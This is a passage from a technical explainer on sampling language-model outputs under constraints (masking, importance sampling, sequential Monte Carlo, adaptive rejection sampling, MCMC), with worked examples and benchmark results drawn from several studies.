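Here h is the hidden Markov model's probability and a is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer tunes. This resembles the locally optimal proposal but differs from it because h also depends on how likely each word is under the hidden Markov model. If the automaton is nondeterministic, the method also counts a string once for each path by which the automaton accepts it. Importance weights correct both errors if there are enough particles.

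Dang and colleagues first had Llama 3.1 8B answer 1,000 requests by calling a function in JSON format, with a limit of 128 tokens. Under ordinary masking, 95.3% of outputs satisfied the constraint with 4 particles and 95.4% with 16. Both new proposals reached 100%. In a format similar to Python, ordinary masking reached 98.1% with 4 particles and 99.2% with 16, and the new proposals again reached 100%.

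The improvement in accuracy was smaller. Ordinary masking produced the right function and arguments in 68.2% of the JSON calls with 2 particles and 69.7% with 16. The hidden Markov proposal with 16,384 hidden states reached 66.5% with 1 particle, 69.2% with 2, 70.5% with 4 and 71.6% with 16. It was therefore more accurate with 4 particles than ordinary masking was with 16. Part of this advantage comes from avoiding invalid outputs, which are always wrong.

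They also tested the proposals on 500 questions that the model had to turn into SQL database queries. The share of queries that returned the right result was:

| Proposal | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masking | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Stricter mask | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| Hidden Markov proposal | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

The hidden Markov proposal was the best with 4 or 8 particles but the worst with one. With one particle, the weights have no effect, so the proposal's errors remain in the output. For a developer who wants a single draft, the better choice is therefore the proposal that writes the best text on its own. With several drafts, it matters more that the proposal produces good strings at least sometimes. However, the differences are small for a test of this size. Each percentage has a standard error of about two points, although using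 the same questions for every proposal makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

Fewer particles do not necessarily mean less computation. In the function-calling test, ordinary masking took 1.08 times as long per token as unconstrained generation, and the stricter mask took 1.10 times as long. The hidden Markov proposal took 3.1 times as long with 1,024 hidden states and 10.2 times as long with 16,384. It must also be trained for each language model, which took two to five hours on one graphics processor, including the time to generate two million training texts.

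At these speeds, a program could generate about nine strings with ordinary masking in the time it takes to generate one with the largest hidden Markov model. Dang and colleagues compare accuracy at equal numbers of particles, not equal running times, so their results do not show that the largest model is worth the extra time. With 16 particles, the smallest model reached 71.5% on the JSON calls, nearly matching the largest while taking less than a third of the time per token. The stricter mask is easier to recommend because it adds almost no time and always produces valid output within the token limit. With eight particles, it was only 0.1 points behind the hidden Markov proposal on SQL.

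## Whether to weigh finished strings or partial ones

Importance sampling weights strings only once they are finished, while sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) also weights them as they grow. Both methods converge to the same posterior. They differ in how many strings and what kind of scores they need, and in how varied the resulting strings are.

### The case for waiting

Strings drawn separately are independent, so a developer can generate them in parallel, stop at any time, and add more later. Independence also makes errors easier to judge, because the standard formulas for the error of an average apply to a single set of strings.

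Weighting finished strings requires only the final score φ(y). Many useful scores have no natural version for partial text. For example, a proof checker that accepts or rejects complete proofs cannot score the first half of one. To use SMC, the developer has to write or train a second function that scores unfinished strings.

The drawback, as Xefteri and colleagues point out, is that the program often completes strings that showed early signs of being poor.

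### Extend, reweight, resample

SMC scores a partial string s with a shaping function ψ(s), an estimate of the expected future score ψ*(s). In Xefteri and colleagues' version, the program works as follows:

1. Start with M empty strings, each with the weight ψ(empty).
2. Extend each unfinished string s by a token x from the proposal, and multiply its weight by p(x | s)ψ(sx) / (Q(x | s)ψ(s)). If x is EOS, the string is finished, and the final score φ(s) takes the place of ψ(sx).
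3. Compute the effective sample size of the M weights. If it is below a chosen fraction of M, resample: draw M strings from the current set, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their weights, and give each the average of the old weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every string is finished, then use the weights as in importance sampling.

Giving every string the average weight after resampling keeps Ẑ unbiased. Each round of resampling adds randomness and duplicates, so programs usually resample only when the weights have become uneven. Xefteri and colleagues resample when the effective sample size falls below a quarter of M.

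If the program never resamples, the shaping function has no effect. For a finished string y with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the scores multiply to

ψ(empty) × ψ(y₁)/ψ(empty) × ψ(y₁y₂)/ψ(y₁) × … × φ(y)/ψ(y) = φ(y)

Each ψ appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels. The other factors multiply to p(y)/Q(y), which gives the usual importance weight, p(y)φ(y)/Q(y). The shaping function therefore only affects which partial strings the program copies or drops.

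### A score that only checks validity

In the running example, suppose the masked model has ten particles, of which nine have written "cold" and one has written "light". If ψ only checks whether a valid ending is still possible, it is 1 after either word. All the weights are then equal, so the effective sample size is 10 and the program does not resample. Even if it did, the new set would contain nine copies of "cold" on average. The weights become uneven only after the mask has forced the word "rain", when the strings are already finished.

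With the exact future scores, the weights after the first word are 0.1 for "cold" and 0.8 for "light". "Cold" then has 0.9/1.7 = 53% of the total weight, so the resampled set contains on average 5.3 copies of "cold" and 4.7 of "light", which are the posterior proportions. After resampling, every string has a weight of 0.17. This weight doesn't change when the mask adds "rain", because the factor for that step is 0.1 × 1/0.1 = 1 after "cold" and 0.8 × 1/0.8 = 1 after "light".

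Weighting the ten finished strings would also have given "cold rain" 53%, so correcting the proportions earlier does not make the answer more accurate here. Resampling is useful when the program still has text to write after the correction.

### Why resampling helps with long texts

In the earlier example of twenty phrases that must each end in "rain", texts with at least ten "light rain" phrases have 48% of the posterior probability, but a masked model hardly ever writes one. A program that weights 100 finished texts returns such a text less than 0.1% of the time.

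Now suppose the program uses SMC with 100 particles and resamples after every phrase. Each round corrects the proportions for the latest phrase, and the program continues from the corrected set. A phrase's weight does not depend on the phrases before it, so each phrase of the returned text is "cold rain" with probability 0.540, the same as if the program had weighted 100 single phrases. This is close to the correct 0.529. The returned text has at least ten "light rain" phrases a little under 45% of the time.

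This works even with a score that only checks validity, because each phrase meets its constraint before the next one starts. If every constraint applied only at the end of the text, the weights would stay equal until then, and SMC with this score would do no better than importance sampling.

### Estimating the weight without a full mask

With masking as the proposal, each step multiplies the weight by L, the total probability of the permitted tokens. Lipkin and colleagues' method of drawing and checking one token at a time avoids building the full mask, but by itself it does not provide L. Their full algorithm, adaptive weighted rejection sampling (AWRS), gets an unbiased estimate of L by continuing the search:

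1. Draw tokens, removing the invalid ones, until a valid token x appears. Let R be the total original probability of the removed tokens.
2. Keep drawing in the same way, without putting the invalid tokens back, until a valid token appears again. It may be x a second time.
3. Let n be the number of invalid tokens drawn in both steps. Add x to the string and multiply the weight by

L̂ = (1 − R) / (n + 1)

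After "cold", the only permitted word is "rain", so L is 0.1. The possible results are:

| Words drawn | Probability | L̂ |
|---|---|---|
| rain, rain | 0.01 | 1 |
| rain, beer, rain | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| beer, rain, rain | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The average is 0.01 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.1, the correct value. Putting invalid tokens back and dividing 1 by the number of draws needed to get a valid one would be simpler, but the result averages 0.26.

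SMC can use independent, unbiased estimates in place of the exact factors, because Ẑ remains unbiased. The estimates make the weights noisier, and in the running example the effective sample size falls from 40% of M to 28%.

The expected number of invalid tokens before the first valid one is

Σ p(x | s) / (p(x | s) + L), summed over all invalid tokens x

An invalid token contributes much to this sum only if its probability is comparable to L or higher. Suppose L is 0.1, one invalid token has a probability of 0.85, and 100,000 others share the remaining 0.05. The sum is then about 1.4, while a full mask would need more than 100,000 checks.

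In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, AWRS typically checked two or three tokens per step. Full masking was practical on only one of Lipkin and colleagues' five tasks, writing strings that match a pattern. It took 6.91 seconds per string, compared with 0.13 seconds for the adaptive sampler without weights, and accuracy was about the same. The table gives scores for all five tasks, with seconds per example in brackets. The score is accuracy, except in the molecule task, where it measures how drug-like the molecules are.

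| Task | One string, adaptive sampler | Ten finished strings from the prior | SMC from the prior, ten particles | SMC with AWRS, five particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.569 (1.07) | 0.600 (2.76) | 0.596 (2.89) | 0.608 (5.33) |
| JSON | 0.781 (3.78) | 0.845 (6.24) | 0.866 (6.31) | 0.903 (10.51) |
| Planning goals | 0.180 (0.77) | 0.205 (4.55) | 0.479 (3.20) | 0.528 (2.62) |
| Molecules | 0.568 (0.58) | 0.539 (1.96) | 0.549 (2.04) | 0.568 (1.52) |
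| Text patterns | 0.993 (0.13) | 0.781 (0.28) | 0.796 (0.20) | 0.990 (0.36) |

The two methods with ten strings use the same proposal, so comparing them isolates the effect of checking and resampling partial strings. SMC more than doubled accuracy on planning goals and made little difference elsewhere. On planning goals, the checker simulates a plan and can reject a goal that the model has only partly written. The unaided model was right only 3% of the time, so most of its strings needed rejecting.

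SMC with AWRS also changes the proposal, which accounts for much of its advantage. On text patterns, a single unweighted string from AWRS beat ten strings from the prior, with or without resampling. On database queries, SMC with AWRS took almost twice as long as weighting finished strings, and its lead of less than one percentage point is well within the margin of error.

### How many particles SMC needs

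In March 2026, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, proved an upper bound on SMC's error when the proposal is the prior. It depends on the length n of the text, the number of particles M and two other quantities:

- **C, the coverage per step.** No token may raise the expected future score by more than a factor of C. For each token, this factor is also the ratio of its next-token probability under the posterior to that under the prior.
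- **D, the shaping error.** At every step, the posterior's distribution over partial strings may have a chi-squared divergence of at most D from the distribution proportional to p(s)ψ(s).

The probability that SMC returns a string from any given set then differs from the posterior probability of that set by at most

n × √(C(1 + D)/M)

With C = 2, D = 1 and n = 100, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes 4 million particles, and texts twice as long take 16 million. These numbers are impractical, but they grow with the square of the length instead of exponentially. Zhu and Lu's exponential lower bound is consistent with this because the scores in their hard cases are poor estimates of ψ*.

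Golowich and colleagues also show that the divergence at each step equals

(average of ψ/ψ*) × (average of ψ*/ψ) − 1

with both averages taken under the posterior. After the first word of the running example, a score that only checks validity gives 5.88 × 0.43 − 1 = 1.53. The rough estimates 0.2 for "cold" and 0.6 for "light" give 0.26. Multiplying all scores by the same number changes nothing. Previous theory of this kind required ψ to be close to ψ* for every partial string, while this result requires accuracy only on average.

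The bound grows with length even if the scores are exact and D is zero. To prove that some growth is unavoidable, Golowich and colleagues use a model that writes random bits and a potential that doubles for every 1. Under the posterior, each bit is 1 with probability 2/3. SMC lowers this probability by about 0.15/M, because small sets of weighted particles stay too close to the proposal. In a text of 10,000 bits, ten particles give about 150 too few 1s on average, which is three times the standard deviation of the true number. For a text of n bits, the shortfall is proportional to n/M and the standard deviation to √n, so M must grow at least in proportion to √n to keep the shortfall from outgrowing the standard deviation.

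A single particle would be enough in this case if the program used the exact scores to choose each token. The error comes from normalising the weights within a small set. Golowich and colleagues avoid it with a variant that uses rejection sampling at every step. The program picks a random string s from the current set, extends it by a token x and keeps the result with probability ψ(sx)/(ηψ(s)), where η is an upper bound on ψ(sx)/ψ(s). It repeats this until it has kept M strings. With exact scores, the output follows the posterior for any M, and the program needs about η draws for each string it keeps.

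Another variant accepts the result of a whole SMC run with probability proportional to Ẑ, capped at 1, and otherwise starts again. If every ψ(s) is within a constant factor of ψ*(s), the number of particles required grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, and the error shrinks exponentially as M increases.

Golowich and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every method that decides which partial strings to keep without using the scores of longer ones. In their setting, scores can be wrong by a factor of up to e³, about 20, and a token can at most double the expected future score. Even with these limits, no such method succeeds with log n / (4 log log n) particles for all large n, where n is the length in tokens. In some cases it will almost never return strings from a set that has at least half of the posterior probability. No fixed number of particles is therefore enough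 for all lengths. But the bound grows so slowly that it is only 1.3 for a text of a million tokens, so it hardly matters in practice. Nobody knows where between the two bounds the number of particles needed lies.

### A test with a known posterior

SMC's distance from the posterior is hard to measure when nobody can sample the posterior. Golowich and colleagues solve this with a task they call prompt switching. The prior is a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with one prompt, and the potential is the probability of the text under a second prompt divided by its probability under the first. The posterior is then the model with the second prompt, which can be sampled directly. The same ratio, computed for a partial text, gives ψ* exactly.

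One experiment tested the effect of bad scores by using the same story prompt for the prior and the posterior and distorting ψ with a third prompt, which asked for the story in another style, such as a news article. The distortion disappeared by the last token. The experiment covered 50 such cases, with 200 SMC runs on each, using 32 particles and texts of 64 tokens. The error was larger when the distorted scores led to a distribution further from the posterior. In a separate test with exact scores, the error was larger when the posterior was further from the prior. Both results agree with the theory, although the measure of error is crude. It compares the average log probabilities of SMC's tokens under the two prompts with those of true samples, so an output could match on these averages and still have the wrong distribution.

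Golowich and colleagues then compared SMC with two other methods, using 2 to 128 particles. SMC had a consistently smaller error and improved as they added particles. The other methods were best-of-N selection and what they call sequential importance sampling, which draws a string from the locally optimal proposal and never corrects for mistakes in ψ. A relative error of ε in the scores can then add up to a total error proportional to ε√n. The comparison is good evidence that resampling corrects for flawed scores, but since neither method weights a set of finished strings, it doesn't show how much better SMC is than weighting strings only once they are finished.

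The measured divergences were also much larger than the number of particles, so the error bound provides no guarantee in these experiments. SMC still worked well with the scores, which suggests that the theory is too pessimistic.

### What resampling costs

Resampled strings are no longer independent, because copies share their opening. In the example with twenty phrases and 100 particles, two of the final texts have about a 39% chance of descending from the same copy of the first phrase. With ten particles, the chance is 98%, so the final texts are mostly different endings to a single opening. Xefteri and colleagues describe this loss of diversity as a trade-off for strings that tend to represent the posterior better. The loss matters little to a user who needs one text, but a user who needs a hundred varied texts has to run SMC many times.

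Bad intermediate scores can also be worse than none. Suppose ψ is correct for "light", at 0.8, but gives "cold" 0.01 instead of 0.1. In a set of nine copies of "cold" and one of "light", "cold" then has only 10% of the total weight. Resampling has a one-in-three chance of removing every copy of "cold", in which case the program is certain to return "light rain". Any surviving copies of "cold" later receive ten times the weight of "light", so the answer is still right in the limit of many particles. Without resampling, however, the mistake would have cancelled, and the same ten strings would have given "cold" the correct 53%.

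A developer can estimate ψ* without training by letting the model continue each partial string a few times and averaging the final scores. With two continuations, both end in "beer", giving an estimate of zero, 81% of the time after "cold" but only 4% after "light". The program drops any string with an estimate of zero, so it returns "cold rain" only 18% of the time instead of 53%. The developer can prevent this by adding a small positive number to every estimate.

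Resampling can also mislead when weights drop at different steps, because it favours strings whose weights have not dropped yet. With masking and a validity check, for example, a finished "cold rain" has a weight of 0.1, while a string that has only reached "cold" still has a weight of 1, although its weight is about to fall just as much.

Xefteri and colleagues' shaping function is a parser that sees only the text so far. On its own, it has an F1 score of 69 to 72, compared with 95 for the parser that supplies the final likelihood. SMC still beat importance sampling in most of their tests, but it did slightly worse when the prompt for Llama included five examples, possibly because early correction helps less when the prompt is good, while the parser's mistakes still cause SMC to drop good sentences.

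Weighing finished strings is therefore safer for short texts, or when little is known about a string before it ends. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), which weighs partial strings, is worth its extra complexity when texts are long and the program can detect most problems soon after they occur.

### Revising finished strings

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) takes one finished string and revises it repeatedly. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, the program starts with a masked string y, keeps the text up to some position and generates a new ending with the mask. It accepts the revised string y′ with probability

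min(1, p(y′)q(y | y′) / (p(y)q(y′ | y)))

where q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ as a revision of y. Both strings satisfy the constraint, and Z cancels. If the program always has some chance of rewriting the whole string, the distribution of y converges to the posterior as the number of revisions grows.

If every revision rewrites the whole string, the method is independent Metropolis–Hastings. In the running example, the program always accepts a change from "cold rain" to "light rain", and accepts the reverse one time in eight. The paper also tests two kinds of partial revision, one that cuts the string at a random point and one that is more likely to cut where the model was uncertain about the next token.

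On 36 tasks that involved writing formulas, loop invariants and parse trees, ten revisions reduced the measured KL divergence relative to masking alone by a factor of 5.1 with complete rewrites, 2.4 with cuts at uncertain points and 2.1 with random cuts. The ranking is more reliable than the factors, because the measure differs from the distance to the posterior by an unknown constant. Each method also had the same number of revisions, although a complete rewrite generates about twice as many tokens as a revision with a random cut.

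The second experiment tested software by fuzzing, which is running a program on many automatically generated inputs to find bugs. The model wrote 100 test scripts for the database SQLite, and a fuzzing tool then varied them for an hour. Without a mask, only 2 of 500 scripts had been valid. The tool reached 28.3% of the branches in SQLite's code when it started from masked scripts, and 33.7% when it started from scripts revised ten times at uncertain points. For a library that reads XML, the shares were 10.7% and 12.8%. Complete rewrites again came closest to the posterior, but they reached slightly fewer branches than either kind of partial revision.

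Separate MCMC chains share no ancestors and can run in parallel, so MCMC avoids SMC's loss of diversity. It also struggles with long texts, because changing an early word means rewriting everything after it. With twenty phrases, a typical masked draft contains two "light rain" phrases and a typical posterior text contains about nine. "Light rain" has eight times the weight of "cold rain", so the program would accept the draft as a replacement for the posterior text with probability 8⁻⁷, or about one in two million. As a result, the early phrases hardly ever change once the later ones are right.

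A sampler can also combine the two methods by using MCMC to vary the copies that SMC creates. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for Python programs, with 16 particles and blocks of 64 tokens. Unit tests and a syntax check provide the intermediate scores. When resampling creates copies with low scores, the sampler rewrites their last block, then generates two continuations of each version to decide whether to accept the change.

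On the programming benchmark HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B solved 78.7% of problems with SMC alone and 87.8% with lookahead and rewriting added. DeepSeek-Math-7B improved from 62.8% to 78.1%. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues credit the lookahead and write that scores for partial text often lead SMC into local optima. However, they added both steps together, so either could be responsible. The two steps also aim at different distributions, so the method is more a search for good programs than a sampler for one posterior.

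On 82 of the problems, plain SMC's accuracy leveled off at about 73% beyond 16 particles, while the combined method reached 94% with about 144,000 tokens per problem. Best-of-N selection also leveled off at 73%, but it ranked finished programs by the model's own probability rather than by the unit tests. Weighting finished programs by the same tests might have done better.

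## Whether a closer match to the posterior gives better text

For someone who asks a model for a database query, sampling from the posterior is worthwhile only if it gives correct queries more often. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed specifying generation tasks as posteriors and replacing ordinary decoding with sequential Monte Carlo (SMC). Loula and colleagues built on this system and tested it on four tasks. They attribute their gains in accuracy to better approximation of the posterior. Golowich and colleagues found mathematics problems on which SMC was more accurate when its scores fitted the posterior less well, and they suspect that a theory of sampling cannot fully explain SMC's accuracy.

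### What a close match guarantees

Let A(Q) be the probability that a string drawn from Q is good, by whatever standard the user applies. The total variation distance between Q and P is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of strings. The good strings are one such set, so

|A(Q) − A(P)| ≤ total variation distance between Q and P

A sampler within 0.05 of the posterior therefore produces good text at a rate within five percentage points of the posterior's. But the posterior itself may produce good text more or less often than a cruder method does. In the running example, switching from masking to exact inference raises the probability of "light rain" from 10% to 47% and lowers that of "cold rain" from 90% to 53%. The switch helps a user who needs "light rain" but hurts one who needs "cold rain".

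### Four tasks and seven methods

Loula and colleagues used a mask for grammar and, for each task, a costlier score that they could not build into it.

| Task | What the model writes | What the costly score checks |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | A formal goal for a block-stacking puzzle | Whether a plan known to be correct achieves the goal as written so far |
| Molecules | A new molecule in a text notation | Whether the atoms' bonds are chemically possible |
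| Data science | A Python program | Whether the program runs on a test case without an error |
| Database queries | An SQL query | Whether each column belongs to the table queried |

The experiments used Llama models with 8 billion parameters, except in data science, where the model had 70 billion. The larger model already wrote valid Python, so that task needed no mask. The methods use up to four components: the mask, the weights L₁ × L₂ × … that correct for the mask, a score that takes more computation, and resampling. All weighted methods used ten particles. The results are accuracies, except for molecules, which are rated for drug-likeness on a scale from 0 to 1.

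| Method | Goal inference | Molecules | Data science | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Mask | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Mask, mask weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Mask, mask weights, resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | – | 0.596 |
| Mask, costly score | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Mask, mask weights, costly score | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
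| All four | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

The full method did best on every task, although its lead on database queries was negligible. On some tasks, it also made up for using a smaller model. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters and all four components scored 0.517 on molecules, far above the larger model with only a mask. The smaller model scored only 0.348 on database queries.

The compute-intensive score brought some of the largest gains, but adding it changes the posterior as well as the method, and those gains come from extra information about what the user wants. The effect of better inference can be measured only from the results for the mask weights and resampling. The mask weights alone gave modest gains on molecules and database queries and made no significant difference on goal inference. Resampling helped much more, except on database queries.

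### Did accuracy follow the divergence?

Loula and colleagues also estimated how close the methods that use the compute-intensive score came to the posterior. A higher average log Ẑ suggests a closer match, but only when comparing methods on the same problem, because log Z differs between problems. They therefore ran each method 100 times on one problem of typical difficulty per task. Sometimes all ten strings violate the constraint, which would make the divergence infinite, so they analysed a version of each method that restarts until it finds a valid string.

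Omitting the mask weights made the approximation significantly worse on every task. Resampling significantly improved it on goal inference and data science, but not on molecules or database queries. Loula and colleagues consider these trends consistent with the accuracies. The two do agree for database queries, where the mask weights improved both measures and resampling improved neither. But on goal inference and molecules, adding the mask weights to the compute-intensive score brought the output closer to the posterior without significantly improving quality. Resampling also raised the drug-likeness of molecules from 0.404 to 0.577 without significantly changing the divergence. The estimates cover only one problem per task, so they can neither establish nor rule out a general link.

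Another test of the link is to increase the number of particles. Importance sampling and SMC have the same target, so with enough particles their accuracies must converge. The next table compares them using 8-billion-parameter models for all tasks:

| Task | Importance sampling, 5 particles | Importance sampling, 50 particles | SMC, 5 particles | SMC, 50 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | 0.216 | 0.393 | 0.319 | 0.611 |
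| Molecules | 0.411 | 0.389 | 0.552 | 0.569 |
| Data science | 0.204 | 0.218 | 0.224 | 0.292 |
| Database queries | 0.611 | 0.626 | 0.620 | 0.622 |

On database queries the two methods agree, so both may be close to the posterior, with little left to gain from better inference. On the other three tasks they still differ by 7 to 22 points with 50 particles, so at least one of them is far from the posterior. If SMC is closer, as the divergence estimates suggest for goal inference and data science, these results support Loula and colleagues' view.

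A stranger gap appears on goal inference without the compute-intensive score, where accuracy with 50 particles was 0.069 for importance sampling and 0.595 for SMC. Both methods target the model's distribution over grammatical goals, and their weights contain no information about whether a goal is correct. Either importance sampling misses most of the posterior, or resampling improves accuracy by moving the samples away from the posterior. The divergence estimates don't cover these two methods, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

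Loula and colleagues' last piece of evidence concerns the weights themselves. They correlated the total weight of each group of outputs with the same meaning with that group's score:

| Method | Goal inference | Molecules | Data science | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, mask weights | 0.138 | 0.218 | 0.217 | 0.810 |
| Mask, mask weights, costly score | 0.677 | 0.570 | 0.289 | 0.796 |
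| All four | 0.793 | 0.826 | 0.370 | 0.810 |

The correlations rise with accuracy, so the weights are a useful measure of confidence, especially for database queries. Part of the rise is probably automatic. A string that fails the computationally intensive check has a weight of zero and is nearly always wrong, which raises the correlation even if the other weights are uninformative.

### Mathematics problems

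Golowich and colleagues tested SMC on mathematics problems from MATH500 and AIME. A small Qwen model wrote the solutions, and a larger model, trained to judge partial solutions, supplied the shaping function. They compared SMC with best-of-N selection, using 32 strings for each and 100 runs per problem. Earlier studies had reported only average gains, which could hide losses on many problems. SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the vast majority of individual problems.

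This comparison provides little evidence about fidelity to the posterior, because the program returned the highest-scoring final particle instead of sampling one according to its weight. In effect, it ran best-of-N selection on a set of particles that SMC had already improved.

Golowich and colleagues tested this more directly on ten MATH500 problems by varying how sharply the judge's scores distinguished good partial solutions from bad ones. They estimated the chi-squared divergence between the posterior's distribution over partial solutions and the distribution defined by the scores. Their error bound for SMC grows with this divergence, which suggests that accuracy should fall as the divergence rises. Accuracy often rose instead, even when they chose the final particle at random.

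They suspect that sharper scores remove more of the faulty partial solutions but also some of the good ones. Suppose a model begins a solution in one of three ways, with equal probability, and these openings lead to the right answer 50%, 25% and 10% of the time. If the scores equal these success rates, SMC selects the openings in the posterior proportions, 59%, 29% and 12%. A model that then finishes without further control is right 38% of the time. Raising the scores to the fourth power changes the proportions to 94%, 6% and 0.2%, which increases the chi-squared divergence from 0 to 10 and accuracy from 38% to 48%.

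The posterior in these problems is the model's distribution over solutions given that the answer is correct, so a sampler that matched it exactly would have 100% accuracy. A program that always wrote the same correct solution would too, even though its distribution could be very far from the posterior. Golowich and colleagues therefore call for a theory in which a sampler needs to cover only part of the posterior.

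The evidence comes from only ten problems, and the divergence describes the intermediate scores. Nobody measured how far SMC's finished solutions were from the posterior. The experiment shows only that more accurate scores are not always more useful to SMC, not that output further from the posterior is better.

### Combining several models

When a program combines two models, the developer has to choose the target distribution, and this choice determines what better inference can achieve. Chan and colleagues compare four ways of combining the probabilities that two models give to a string: the minimum, the product (strictly, the geometric mean), the average and the maximum. They rescale each set of results to sum to 1.

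Suppose a question has three possible answers, of which the first is correct. One model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The models agree on the correct answer and make different mistakes. Exact sampling then has the following accuracy:

| Combination | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 67% |
| Product | 47% |
| Average | 40% |
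| Maximum | 29% |

When the target is the average of the two models' distributions, its accuracy is the average of their accuracies. A sampler can therefore be more accurate than the stronger model only if it fails to match the target. Chan and colleagues confirmed that the accuracy of their SMC sampler approached this average as they added particles.

They tested combinations of Llama, Qwen and Phi models, and of two prompts for the same model, on database queries, school mathematics, word sorting, multiple-choice questions and JSON. The combination usually beat the better of its two components, except on multiple-choice questions, and the minimum performed best overall. To measure the effect of inference, they correlated log Ẑ with accuracy, standardising both within each question to control for difficulty. The correlations were mostly positive and significant for the minimum and the product,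 but weak and mostly negative for the average and the maximum. So a closer match helped when the target favoured answers on which the components agreed.

### A small model as a language tutor

McCurdy and colleagues used SMC to make small models use a particular grammatical construction when writing an English tutor's lines. They scored partial text with a quick search for telltale words such as "enjoy", and used the parser only on the finished text. Their main test covered five constructions, each in five conversational settings, with five runs per setting. They used another language model, GPT-5-nano, to judge whether the construction was present.

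The smallest model, Qwen 2 with 0.5 billion parameters, improved from 58% with one particle to 98% with eight. The previous best published result was 96%, from a Llama model 140 times as large. Human judges also found a gain in a small sample, identifying the construction in 35% of texts with one particle and 98% with sixteen.

One baseline was a form of best-of-M selection that returned the most probable of M strings, measured per token. The advantage of SMC over it was largest for the smallest models, but the baseline did not use the grammar check at all. Rejection sampling is a fairer comparison, because it applies the same parser to finished strings:

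| Strings | SMC | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 36% |
| 4 | 95% | 70% |
| 8 | 98% | 82% |

Even with 32 strings, rejection sampling reached only 91%. But the two columns are not quite comparable. With one string, as in the first row, SMC cannot select among several, so both methods simply draw from the model. Their scores still differ because a string that fails the parser's check counts as a failure for rejection sampling, while SMC returns it and GPT-5-nano may accept it. This may also explain some of the gap at eight strings.

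Larger models rarely require SMC. Even for Llama 3.1 8B, SMC could add little when the prompt included detailed instructions and examples. In a test on 1,218 constructions, GPT-5.4, OpenAI's flagship at the time, produced the target construction in 95% of cases at the lowest difficulty level and 96% at the highest by prompting alone. Llama 3.1 8B with 16 particles reached 89% and 75%, using checks that GPT-5.4 had written. SMC is therefore mainly useful for models that must run on a learner's own device.

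Producing more of the required constructions did not always improve the conversation. In the main test, human ratings of the smallest model's replies rose from 2.3 to 3.6 out of 5 when the number of particles increased from one to 16, perhaps because a weak model's grammatical failures often come with other faults. A second test required up to six constructions in one reply. Increasing the particles from one to 32 raised the average share of targets met from 49% to 78%, but automated ratings fell slightly, from 4.12 to 3.94 for appropriateness and from 4.20 to 4.02 for relevance. One reply with six targets mentions "the most romantic tea party in the south" in a remark about sipping whiskey. The reply satisfies the grammar, and the potential does not penalise its oddness.

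McCurdy and colleagues always returned the string with the highest weight, so their results show that SMC is good at finding strings that satisfy a check, but not whether those strings are distributed like the posterior.

### Scores that measure the wrong thing

The posterior can be no better than the potential allows. Let a be the share of the model's strings that are good, and suppose a yes-or-no check accepts good strings with probability s and bad ones with probability f. Then the share of good strings under the posterior is

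A(P) = a × s / (a × s + (1 − a) × f)

If 20% of a model's programs are correct, and the check accepts every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones, then half the programs drawn from the posterior are correct. Using more particles cannot raise the share above half, unless the sampler's remaining error happens to favor correct programs. A check that accepts every correct program but only 5% of incorrect ones would raise the share to 83%.

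The checks in Loula and colleagues' experiments have this weakness. Their data science check detects errors while a program runs but ignores its output, so a program that runs without errors and prints the wrong answer passes. In goal inference, a description that lists only one of five required block positions also passes, because the correct plan puts that block there. These checks are still useful because they reject many bad strings and rarely reject a good one.

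Judges can make similar mistakes, which distorts the measured benefit. McCurdy and colleagues found that GPT-5-nano had accepted a text as an example of "enjoy" followed by an "-ing" verb, although the text only named the pattern, as "enjoying" + "ing".

Posterior sampling limits the damage from rare errors in a score better than best-of-N selection does, because it still weights each string by its prior probability. If the model writes a worthless string once in a thousand drafts and a yes-or-no check accepts it, its posterior probability is 0.001/Z. With Z at 0.17 that is 0.6%, whereas the share of worthless strings that best-of-N returns can grow with N, as in the earlier example of over-optimisation. The check has to be more accurate when the desired property is rarer. If only one draft in 500 passes (Z = 0.002), the same worthless string makes up half of the posterior.

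### Priors that favour poor text

For a yes-or-no constraint, the posterior preserves the model's relative probabilities among valid strings, even when worse strings are more probable. If a code model is ten times as likely to write a clumsy solution as a clear one, and both pass the tests, exact inference returns the clumsy solution ten times as often. A cruder method might happen to return the clear solution more often.

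Conditioning can also introduce a preference that the user did not intend. Suppose a model writes texts of one sentence or ten with equal probability, each sentence independently has a 90% chance of meeting the constraint, and a text is valid only if every sentence meets it. A one-sentence text is valid with probability 0.9 and a ten-sentence text with probability 0.35, so 72% of texts under the posterior have one sentence. This is correct for the constraint the developer specified, but a user who wants detailed answers will see it as a fault.

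The remedy in both cases is to change the prior or add another factor to the potential. Changing the prompt is often the easiest way. In McCurdy and colleagues' rejection baseline, Llama 3.1 8B with a basic prompt succeeded 32% of the time with one draft and never more than 73% with up to 32 drafts. With a detailed prompt, it succeeded 93% of the time with one draft. Xefteri and colleagues' results with syntax trees also improved when they gave the model instructions and examples. A developer who wants better text should therefore check the prompt before adding particles.

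### One answer or a sample

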